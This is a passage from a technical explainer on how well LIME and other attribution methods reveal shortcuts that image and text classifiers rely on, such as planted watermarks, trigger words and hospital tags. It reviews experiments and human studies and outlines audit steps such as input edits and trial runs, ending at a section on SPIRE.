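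Their measure penalizes LIME in two ways. If a region extends beyond the altered area, some of its attribution counts as an error even when the coefficient is right. The measure also adds up small errors across regions. Suppose a watermark's region has a coefficient of 0.5, and noise gives each of the other 49 regions a coefficient of about 0.01 or −0.01. The watermark gets only about half of the total attribution, although it would stand out on a map of the coefficients.

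#### Missing and faint watermarks

The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks predicted one class when they detected the watermark and defaulted to the other when they didn't. LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add a missing one. The same limit applies to the missing chest drain in the earlier example. An engineer should therefore explain predictions for both classes, because a tag that predicts arthritis may not appear in the explanations of healthy knees.

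Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each alteration was, for example by printing the watermark in type between 7 and 15 pixels high. The networks relied on the alteration at every level of visibility, so the attributions should have stayed high. SHAP gave more attribution to larger watermarks, while the other combinations of method and alteration followed no consistent trend. This is discouraging for an audit, because a person can often spot a large watermark without using SHAP.

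#### Partly random labels

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with a probability *r* between 0.5 and 1 and reversed it otherwise. The bird doesn't help predict the label at *r* = 0.5, but predicts it as well as the watermark does at *r* = 1. For values of *r* in between, they used Shapley values to estimate how much the watermark contributed to the network's accuracy.

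For a perfect network and *r* = 0.8, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the watermark alone gives 1, and the bird alone gives at most 0.8. The watermark adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 0.2 if it comes after the bird, so its average contribution is at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. In general, its share is at least 1.5 − *r*.

SHAP's attributions to the watermark fell as *r* rose, as this calculation allows, but its attributions to the other alterations did not follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues find it worrying that many explanations conflict with the Shapley range. But the comparison is loose, because their calculation divides credit for the network's accuracy on a whole data set, while SHAP divides credit for its output on one image. A network could use the watermark for some images and the bird for others.

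#### Following a network as it learns

A network relies more on the planted feature as its accuracy rises above 50%, so Zhou and colleagues also applied the explanation methods to networks at different stages of training. SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose with accuracy in most cases. For the other methods and alterations, attribution rose only slightly or erratically.

He and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They take a trained network, continue training it so that a small pattern in the image triggers a chosen label, and save copies along the way. For each copy, they record the probability of that label and how much of the pattern falls within the top 10% of the explanation. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.979 for a gradient map and 0.607 for LIME. This shows that LIME's attribution can rise and fall for reasons other than the network's reliance on the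 pattern, though one example can't establish that LIME is generally worse at tracking that reliance.

### Planted words

The most detailed results for LIME come from text. Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using made-up words that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single word.** The word "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Word in context.** The words "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special word is also present.
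- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They inserted these words at random positions in copies of real texts, changed the labels to match, and added the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither word was informative on its own.

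The tests used three collections of texts: short film reviews of about 20 words, reviews about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or not. Each collection was used to train two networks, BERT and an LSTM, which is an older type that reads text word by word. Both were right on at least 99.7% of the texts that contained a shortcut, while networks that had never seen the planted words were right on 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the shortcuts.

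Bastings and colleagues measured precision, which is the share of planted words that an explanation ranks at the very top. For a single word, only the highest-ranked word counts, and for two words, the highest two. They also measured how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted words, where the best possible result is 1 for a single word and 2 for a pair. With 3,000 altered copies and removed words replaced by "UNK", LIME's precision was as follows, with the average rank in brackets:

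| Network and texts | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, short reviews | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) |
| LSTM, long reviews | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) |
| LSTM, comments | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| BERT, short reviews | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) |
| BERT, long reviews | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
| BERT, comments | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |

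LIME nearly always put a single planted word at the top of its ranking, even in reviews of about 200 words. When two words were planted, it often found one and missed the other. Its precision for BERT on the comments was 0.59. If it always found at least one of the two words, it found both in only 18% of texts. A reader would have to go through 77 words of the ranking on average to see both.

Part of the reason is that a word gets a smaller coefficient if it works only in combination with others, like a tag that falls across several regions. If the network needs two planted words together, each gets about half the coefficient that a single planted word would get. The noise in the other coefficients stays about the same, so an ordinary word is more likely to rank above a planted one.

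#### Whether both words are the right answer

LIME may also be partly right when it leaves out the second word. Every text in the special test sets contains a complete shortcut, so a network that reads only "#0" or "#1" and ignores the context word would pass the check with 100% accuracy. For the ordered pair, a network could give label 0 whenever "#0" appears before any "#1". Removing "#1" from a text that begins with "#0" would then change nothing. The single words that Bastings and colleagues scattered through ordinary texts discourage such rules, but the check does not rule them out. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with objects in the centre and at the edge.

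For BERT, scoring each word by the length of its gradient placed both words at the top in almost every text, which suggests that the model was sensitive to both. For the LSTM, the same method usually found only one.

#### Settings and other methods

Using more altered copies improved LIME's precision substantially, up to a point. For the single word in comments, precision with BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. For the ordered pair, it rose from 0.51 to 0.75 and then 0.78. For the word in context, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 and then 0.59, so sampling noise was not the main obstacle there.

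The way LIME removed words also affected its precision. For BERT and the word-in-context shortcut in short reviews, precision was 0.88 with "UNK", 0.62 with BERT's mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that "UNK" worked better because it appeared in BERT's training for the task, whereas the mask token appeared only in its earlier, general training. Hase and colleagues had found that the mask token preserved accuracy well, so the replacement that disturbs a network least is not always the one that best exposes a shortcut. Deletion was worse on average, but for the LSTM and the word-in-context shortcut in comments, it raised precision from 0.85 to 0.96.

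The gradient methods depended heavily on the type of network. Averaging each method's precision over the nine combinations of texts and shortcuts gives:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient for BERT. Small changes to that method can make it much less precise. For example, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowers precision on a single-word shortcut in short reviews from 0.99 to 0.41. LIME was never far behind the best method on either network, so it is a sensible choice for an auditor who doesn't know what type of network she is testing or can't get its gradients. All the figures come from one training run per network, so small differences between methods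 may not be reliable.

### Which shortcuts LIME finds

Across the tests, LIME does best when the shortcut is the presence of a single part of the input that the explanation can show separately and that determines the output on its own. Examples are a header word such as "Posting" and a hospital tag, if the segmentation gives the tag its own region. This agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's result for models that check for a single word. LIME is less reliable when the shortcut is a combination of words, a missing mark, or a change in blur or colour that doesn't follow region boundaries.

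No method is best in every test. The length of the gradient beats LIME on BERT but loses to it on the LSTM, and GradientSHAP does best on altered photographs. An auditor therefore can't pick a method from a published ranking and assume it suits her model, which is why Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run on a model with a known shortcut. The tests are also fairly old. Those on photographs used networks such as ResNet-34, and the largest text model, BERT, had 109 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that many developers now use as classifiers.

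The more recent results of Telnoff and colleagues on scanned pages fit the pattern. Nobody planted the identification codes on those pages, so the researchers knew less about what the network relied on, but the shortcut had arisen by itself.

Planted shortcuts tend to be easier to find than natural ones because experimenters make them perfectly predictive, so that the network will learn them. A real hospital tag might accompany arthritis in only 90% of cases, and the network might rely on both the tag and the joint. The ten weak features in Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation are more realistic in this respect, but that test used random forests and a simulated user who already knew what to look for.

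The tests with birds, altered photographs and planted words also scored explanations only for networks that had learned the shortcut. They therefore don't measure how often an explanation raises a false alarm by highlighting a suspicious feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose one in ten knee networks relies on a tag, and LIME highlights the tag for 90% of those networks and 20% of the others. Out of 100 networks, it would highlight the tag for 9 that rely on it and 18 that don't. An engineer who blamed the tag whenever LIME highlighted it would be right only one time in three.

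## Whether people find shortcuts they were not told about

Unlike an experimenter who has planted a shortcut, an auditor has no known answer to check an explanation against, so she has to notice from the highlighted words or regions that something is wrong. The best-known evidence that people can do this with LIME comes from three experiments in the 2016 paper, none of which had a separate control group that worked without explanations.

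### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

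They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

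| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

At least 13 students changed their answer about snow, which is too many to be due to chance. But the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to LIME, because no group answered the questions twice without explanations. The students had longer to look at the photographs the second time, and being asked the same questions again may have made them doubt their first answers. The classifier's two mistakes were also evidence that it relied on snow, and 12 students had already worked this out from the predictions alone.

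This shortcut was also unusually easy to find. Snow appeared in five of the ten photographs, and anyone can recognise it and see that it isn't part of a wolf. The students knew from the third question to look for the classifier's method, and their courses had prepared them to think about misleading correlations. An engineer who checks knee X-rays might see a hospital tag in only one image out of fifty, with nobody asking her how the network works.

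### The same task with comparison groups

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky task with 242 crowd workers and added the missing control groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. Explanations appeared only in the study phase, so participants could not use a heat map to guess the new predictions. Half of the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf did not help. One control group saw no explanations. Another saw sham explanations, which marked eye-catching areas of the photograph without using the network.

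The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for these two groups and for the three methods that did significantly better than no explanation. Occlusion, the most similar of the three to LIME, covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output. Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat map from a network's internal layers.

| Explanation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
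| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Sham | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

People without explanations also improved after the first round, so some of the gain in the 2016 experiment probably came from looking a second time. Occlusion still added 15 percentage points in the last round. This is the best evidence that heat maps help people learn that a network relies on snow. However, Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, and they measured correct guesses rather than whether anyone could name the shortcut.

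The benefit disappeared on a harder task, where none of the six tested methods helped people predict the output of a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not which property of the region matters. Consistent with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Snow is easy to tell from grass, but a faint difference in scanner noise between two hospitals could be as hard to interpret as the difference between the two foxes.

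Methods that scored well on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and in some cases seemed less useful. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most faithful method will best help her notice a problem.

### Choosing and repairing newsgroup classifiers

The other two experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, in which "Posting" and other header words give the class away. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then picks up the names of people who posted often. To measure how well a classifier would do elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They compared a classifier trained on the original messages with one trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand:

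| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which does little better than guessing on the web pages.

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw six-word explanations of both classifiers side by side for six messages, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy word-removal method, and the messages were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Most workers chose correctly in every combination. They did better with submodular pick than with random choice, and when submodular pick was used, they did better with LIME than with the greedy method.

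These workers knew that one of the two classifiers was better and could compare the two lists of words directly, so they didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one network and no cleaned version to compare it with.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that choosing the better of two models from explanations is easy when one model plainly violates people's expectations. They tested this on networks that answer questions about a short passage, pairing an ordinary network with one that had learned to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. With integrated gradients, participants picked the better network 95% of the time. When the alternative was a smaller network that made more mistakes but followed no such rule, they were right 52% of the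 time, no better than guessing. With plain gradients, the figure fell only from 89% to 85%, so the difficulty depends on the explanation method as well as on the models.

In another experiment, González and colleagues asked people to predict the bad network's answers. The network's rule amounts to a shortcut, and nobody told the participants about it. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 16% of the answers, even though they saw the network's actual answer after each attempt. With the ten highest-scoring words highlighted, they predicted 58% when the scores came from integrated gradients and 69% when they came from plain gradients. Some participants may have learned the rule. But the highlighting stayed on while they made their predictions, so others may have just chosen from the highlighted words.

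#### Removing words

In the last of the 2016 experiments, crowd workers tried to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw ten messages with LIME's top ten words and marked the words to remove before retraining. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers, five more workers revised each one, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, though no worker had seen those pages or needed to know anything about machine learning. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

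With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds. LIME showed them at most 300, so they removed at least two-thirds of the words they saw. This suggests that they simply kept the words about religion and removed the rest. They could do this without knowing why "Posting" predicts atheism, which is encouraging for text, where a reader can judge each word by its meaning. The same strategy would be harder to apply to regions of an X-ray.

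Ribeiro and colleagues offer an informal comparison. In a study by Groce and colleagues, participants looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing the serious problems in the data. Researchers had also published classifiers with the same fault for years. This makes it likely that LIME's word lists helped, but the people and the task were different.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

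Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what the shortcut is. They planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For example, the network for hand X-rays estimates a child's stage of development, and the tag appeared on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. The researchers also trained normal networks that did not respond to these shortcuts.

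The study used three main measures. The first, for a known shortcut, compares the explanation of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The second, for an unknown shortcut, compares the explanations that the faulty and the normal network receive for the same untagged image. If the two look alike, a person who sees only untagged images has little chance of noticing the fault. The third, for false alarms, makes the same comparison on tagged images. If those explanations look alike, a user could wrongly conclude that the normal network relies on the tag. A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal map of the tag.

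For methods that score pixels, all the comparisons use the same similarity index as the earlier test with birds and dogs. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for the tag in hand X-rays (guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that keeps only positive contributions):

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
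|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty against normal network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly marked it when the network did not, and the gap between the first two rows is small. The gap vanished on the dog photographs, where the gradient scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network used it. The methods did even worse with blur. On the hand X-rays, none scored above 0.21 against the ideal map, even though the measure assumes that the user knows about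 the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods fail to warn of an unknown shortcut. Guided backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 clearly supports this. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps differed. That difference may still be useless to the engineer, who has only one network. Two normal networks trained from different starting values could also produce rather different maps.

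The concept method, TCAV, gave higher scores to the tag and the stripes when the network relied on them, but only if the user tested those concepts. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones that a radiologist inspects, did not reveal this reliance. Training-example ranking had a similar limit. If the user starts from a tagged image, most of the influential training examples will also have a tag, but she has to pick such an image and notice what the examples share.

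#### The 200-person study

For the human part, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on the same scale from 1 to 5 as in the 54-person study. The median ratings were:

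| Explanation | Not told: normal network | Not told: faulty network | Told: normal network | Told: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty network, whichever explanation they saw. Its median rating was below 3 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV.

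The ratings are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network a point lower than people who saw no explanation, and rated the normal network the same. This shift is in the right direction, and the researchers mark it as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 is undecided, and a hospital might well deploy a network that received it. A lower rating also doesn't mean that anyone identified the shortcut. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, too. People who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty network above the normal one, which makes little sense.

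#### What carries over to LIME

Neither the measurements nor the 200-person study included LIME, Kernel SHAP or any other local surrogate. The false-alarm scores are the least likely of the results to apply to these methods. A gradient map can highlight a tag merely because it has sharp edges, whereas LIME gives a region a coefficient near zero if greying it out leaves the output unchanged. Grey patches can themselves change the output, so LIME could also raise false alarms, but probably not at the same rate. People may also find fifty coloured regions easier to read than SmoothGrad's map of individual pixels.

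Other findings apply to any method that scores parts of an input, including LIME, which also can't highlight a missing tag or a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, a concept method that, like LIME, starts by dividing images into segments. Segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The 200-person study gives a reason to doubt that people will act on an odd-looking explanation when nobody has warned them. It is much weaker evidence about how often a LIME user would notice a tag that had its own brightly coloured region.

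### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people overlook it. They also criticise the similarity measures because, in a test with made-up explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, almost as high as perfect ones. The scores also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether a heat map is better than a list of training examples.

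Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on data with a planted shortcut and 100 on clean data.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each type, and train the second classifier to tell from an explanation which type of network it came from.
3. Test the second classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 50% means that it found no usable information.

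The images were simple computer-generated shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes collections. The planted shortcuts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Cardozo and colleagues used one method from each of three kinds of explanation: integrated gradients, a ranking of influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from the network.

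| Explanation | dSprites: square | Stripe | Noise | 3dshapes: square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

All the scores are above 50%. On 3dshapes, the second classifier recognised faulty networks at least 98% of the time, even when the heat maps came from images that had no shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person.

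This establishes that a planted shortcut can leave traces in explanations of ordinary images. It is less persuasive as an answer to Adebayo and colleagues, because the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly that shortcut and 70 without it. An engineer who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for. The study had no human participants and did not test LIME. A LIME explanation with 50 coefficients can hold far less information than a heat map with a value for every pixel, so it may not retain such faint traces. The two papers are compatible, because an unsuspecting person may miss evidence that a program trained on the right examples can find.

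### Other studies of people and biased models

Several more recent studies look at bias against groups of people, which is relevant because a model that relies on race or gender may also be using a shortcut. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) showed crowd workers a discriminatory model's decision about a candidate for the bar exam. One group saw the candidate's profile and basic facts about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The study tested whether the extra material would persuade people that the model was fair, and concluded, as its title states, that such material leads to unjustified support. With only 27 or 28 people in each group, the size of the effect must be uncertain. The material did not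 include LIME or SHAP attributions, but an audit report could easily present similarly reassuring statistics alongside a LIME chart.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley explanations with no explanation. Each analyst reviewed cases with and without explanations, and the statistical model adjusted for case difficulty and the analyst's experience. The husky experiment lacked this kind of control. However, the study measured accuracy, confidence and time on individual cases, so it tests whether explanations improve decisions made with a model. An analyst could do well on every case without noticing that the model relies on a shortcut.

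More explicit charts of attributions can also help people understand a model's output without helping them much to notice its bias. In an experiment for *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people saw charts of a biased model. Those whose charts explicitly stated the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect understood them better than people with less explicit charts (an effect of 0.68 standard deviations), but noticed only slightly more bias (0.22) and trusted the model only slightly less (0.26). If the ratings followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.22 would mean that a random person with the explicit chart perceived more bias than a random person with a less explicit one about 56% of the time, where 50% is no effect.

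An older result suggests that better surrogates alone won't solve this. According to Adebayo and colleagues, people in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found it hard to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even though they were given its exact coefficients, with no sampling noise or grey patches.

### Choosing which inputs to explain

All of this assumes that the user looks at an input that contains the shortcut. In the husky task, Ribeiro and colleagues made sure of it. An auditor who chooses inputs at random may never see one. If 2% of inputs carry a shortcut, the chance that 50 random explanations all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. For a shortcut in a share *p* of inputs, the number *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is the smallest that satisfies

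(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is roughly 3/*p*:

| Share of inputs with the shortcut | Chance that 50 explanations miss it | Explanations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 59 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 149 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 2,995 |

At the pace of the crowd workers who removed words, an engineer could read 149 explanations in about 54 minutes. That is feasible, but 149 is only the number she needs to encounter a tagged X-ray, and she may not notice the tag. If LIME highlights the tag in 90% of tagged X-rays, and she takes a highlighted tag seriously half the time, only 0.9% of random explanations will alert her, and she needs to read 332. Even this is optimistic because it treats each tag as a fresh chance, when someone who dismisses the first highlighted corner as noise will probably dismiss the next one too.

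#### Submodular pick

The submodular pick method of Ribeiro and colleagues gives each feature an importance score, the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients over all inputs. It first picks the input whose explanation covers features with the highest total importance. It then repeatedly adds the input that increases this total the most, until it has as many explanations as the user is willing to read. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

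If "Posting" has a coefficient of 0.5 in 20 of 1,000 messages, and a common word has a coefficient of 0.1 in 400 of them, their importance scores are √10 (about 3.2) and √40 (about 6.3). The common word ranks higher, but once a chosen message covers it, covering it again adds nothing, so a message with "Posting" becomes more likely to be chosen next. Ten messages chosen at random instead would miss "Posting" about 82% of the time.

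The method can't select a shortcut that LIME fails to detect, and it requires explaining every input. In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took around ten minutes, so 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Matching regions across images is fairly easy for knee X-rays, because they all show the joint in a similar position. The engineer could divide every image with the same grid and treat each square as one feature, so that a tag in the top left corner always falls in the same square.

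A varied selection can also give a false picture of what is typical. Zhou and colleagues tested what a reader could conclude from 1, 10 or 30 SHAP explanations of a film review classifier. Submodular pick showed the reader a wider range of words than random choice did, but the resulting rules were generally less accurate on other reviews because the selection contained few common words. Submodular pick is therefore better suited to finding a suspicious feature than to judging how often the model responds to it.

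#### Sampling by class and by source

The engineer can improve her chances with less work by dividing the X-rays into groups before she samples. To confirm a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the model's output for the class associated with the shortcut, using an input that contains it. If the tag occurs only in images that the network labels as arthritis, and those make up half of the collection, sampling only from them raises the share of tagged images from 2% to 4%, so she needs 74 explanations instead of 149.

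Records of where each image came from can help even more. If the tagged 2% all come from one small hospital that tags every X-ray, an engineer who explains three images from each hospital is certain to see tagged ones. The engineer only has to suspect that hospitals may differ, not that some images have tags. Grouping by scanner, year or department works the same way, but fails if the records omit whatever separates the tagged images from the rest.

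## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the input

Suppose LIME highlights the corner of a knee X-ray where the hospital tag sits, and an engineer suspects that the network relies on the tag. If she is right, adding the tag to an X-ray that lacks one should raise the network's predicted probability of arthritis. She can test this with the same access to the network that LIME needs.

### From a highlighted region to a test

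The test has four steps:

1. Name the feature precisely enough to edit it, since the tag's letters, background and position each call for a different edit.
2. Add the feature to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it, keeping the results realistic. The engineer could copy a real tag at its usual size and place, and paint over existing tags to match the background.
3. Make a harmless edit of the same size to the same images, such as pasting in a patch of ordinary background from another X-ray.
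4. Measure accuracy on unedited images where the feature and the label disagree, such as healthy knees with a tag.

Testing both the addition and the removal of the tag matters for networks like those in the earlier example with a tag and a date stamp. If either mark is enough to trigger the prediction, adding the tag to an X-ray with neither mark exposes the reliance, but removing it from an X-ray with both does not. If the network needs both marks, only the removal exposes the reliance.

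The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls editing the input a direct way to explore a model's behaviour, but notes that choosing the edits generally takes knowledge of the field. An explanation can help by suggesting where to edit.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues call their measure of dependence, the share of predictions that switch to the associated class when they add the tag, the spurious score. In symbols, for a feature *c* and its associated class *j*,

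score = P( *f*(*x* with *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

where *x* is an input without the feature and *f* gives the predicted class.

In an invented example, the engineer takes 200 untagged X-rays that the network labels "no arthritis" and pastes the tag into each. The label changes to "arthritis" for 174 of them, a score of 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.92. A neutral patch of the same size in the same place changes the label for 6 of the 200, a score of 0.03.

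The difference between 0.87 and 0.03 is far too large to be chance, so the tag has an effect that altering the corner in general does not. The interval extends below Adebayo and colleagues' cut-off of 0.85, so she can't be certain that the true score exceeds it. That hardly matters to the hospital, because Adebayo and colleagues chose the cut-off to get clearly faulty models for an experiment, and even a score of 0.5 would be a good reason not to deploy the network.

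The result doesn't identify which property of the tag is responsible. If the neutral patch was dark, the tag differs from it in brightness and sharp edges as well as in its letters. Testing a white rectangle without letters would help separate these properties. Edits can also have side effects, such as hiding a piece of bone or leaving a visible seam. The neutral patch controls for hidden bone because it covers the same pixels, but it controls for the seam only if she pastes it in the same way.

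The score also ignores changes that don't affect the label. If the tag raised the probability of arthritis from 0.05 to 0.45 in all 200 X-rays, the score would be 0. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same name for a different measure, the share of test images for which adding the feature raises the probability of the associated class by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the same network would score 1. In the same study, networks could learn a shortcut from as few as one to three examples in training sets of 50,000 or more. If three of 50,000 training images contained the shortcut, a random sample of 50 images to explain would include at least one of them only about 0.3% of the time.

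### Accuracy when the tag and the disease disagree

Held-out accuracy couldn't separate the two knee networks in the first example, but dividing the same images into groups does. With 1,000 X-rays and the same rates as in that example, the results are:

| Group | X-rays | Accuracy of a network that uses only the tag | Accuracy of a network that uses only the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, tag | 450 | 100% | 90% |
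| Arthritis, no tag | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, tag | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 100% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Comparing the network's performance on real X-rays with and without the tag avoids the seams and grey patches that editing can leave. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If the untagged patients come from a clinic that sees milder arthritis, even a network that ignores the tag could do worse on them. Editing the tag in a single X-ray avoids these group differences. If both tests suggest that the network relies on the tag, one flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

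Arthritic knees without a tag and healthy knees with one are often rare, so accuracy on these groups can be hard to measure precisely. With 50 X-rays, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If every arthritic knee has a tag and no healthy knee does, the groups don't exist, and the tester must rely on edited images or find other data.

### Trial runs

When LIME doesn't highlight the tag, the network may be ignoring it, or LIME may be unable to show it with the chosen segmentation and settings. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run" before examining the real model, in which developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned explanation method highlights it.

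The engineer could train a network of the same type on the hospital's X-rays, using the coin-toss labels and added tags described earlier. After confirming from its accuracy that it uses the tag, she would run LIME with the same settings she plans to use on the real network and count how often the tag's region ranks first. If the region ranks first in only 40 of 200 tagged X-rays, then an explanation of the real network that doesn't highlight a tag would do little to rule out that the network uses one.

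She can imitate the real problem more closely by randomizing only some of the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiment with birds, so that the joint still helps to predict the label. If she keeps 80% of the original labels, an accuracy clearly above 80% on a large test set shows that the network uses the tag.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest adding a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly selected images. An accurate network is unlikely to use the border, and the engineer can confirm that it doesn't by editing the images. The engineer can then estimate LIME's false-alarm rate from how often it highlights the border.

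A trial with a tag provides no evidence about blur, and a network that depends entirely on the tag is an easier case than one that also uses the joint. Failing the trial is therefore more informative than passing it. The trial also requires training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### SPIRE

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), a method that combines editing, group accuracy and repair. The paper applies SPIRE to a network that detects objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

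#### Finding patterns

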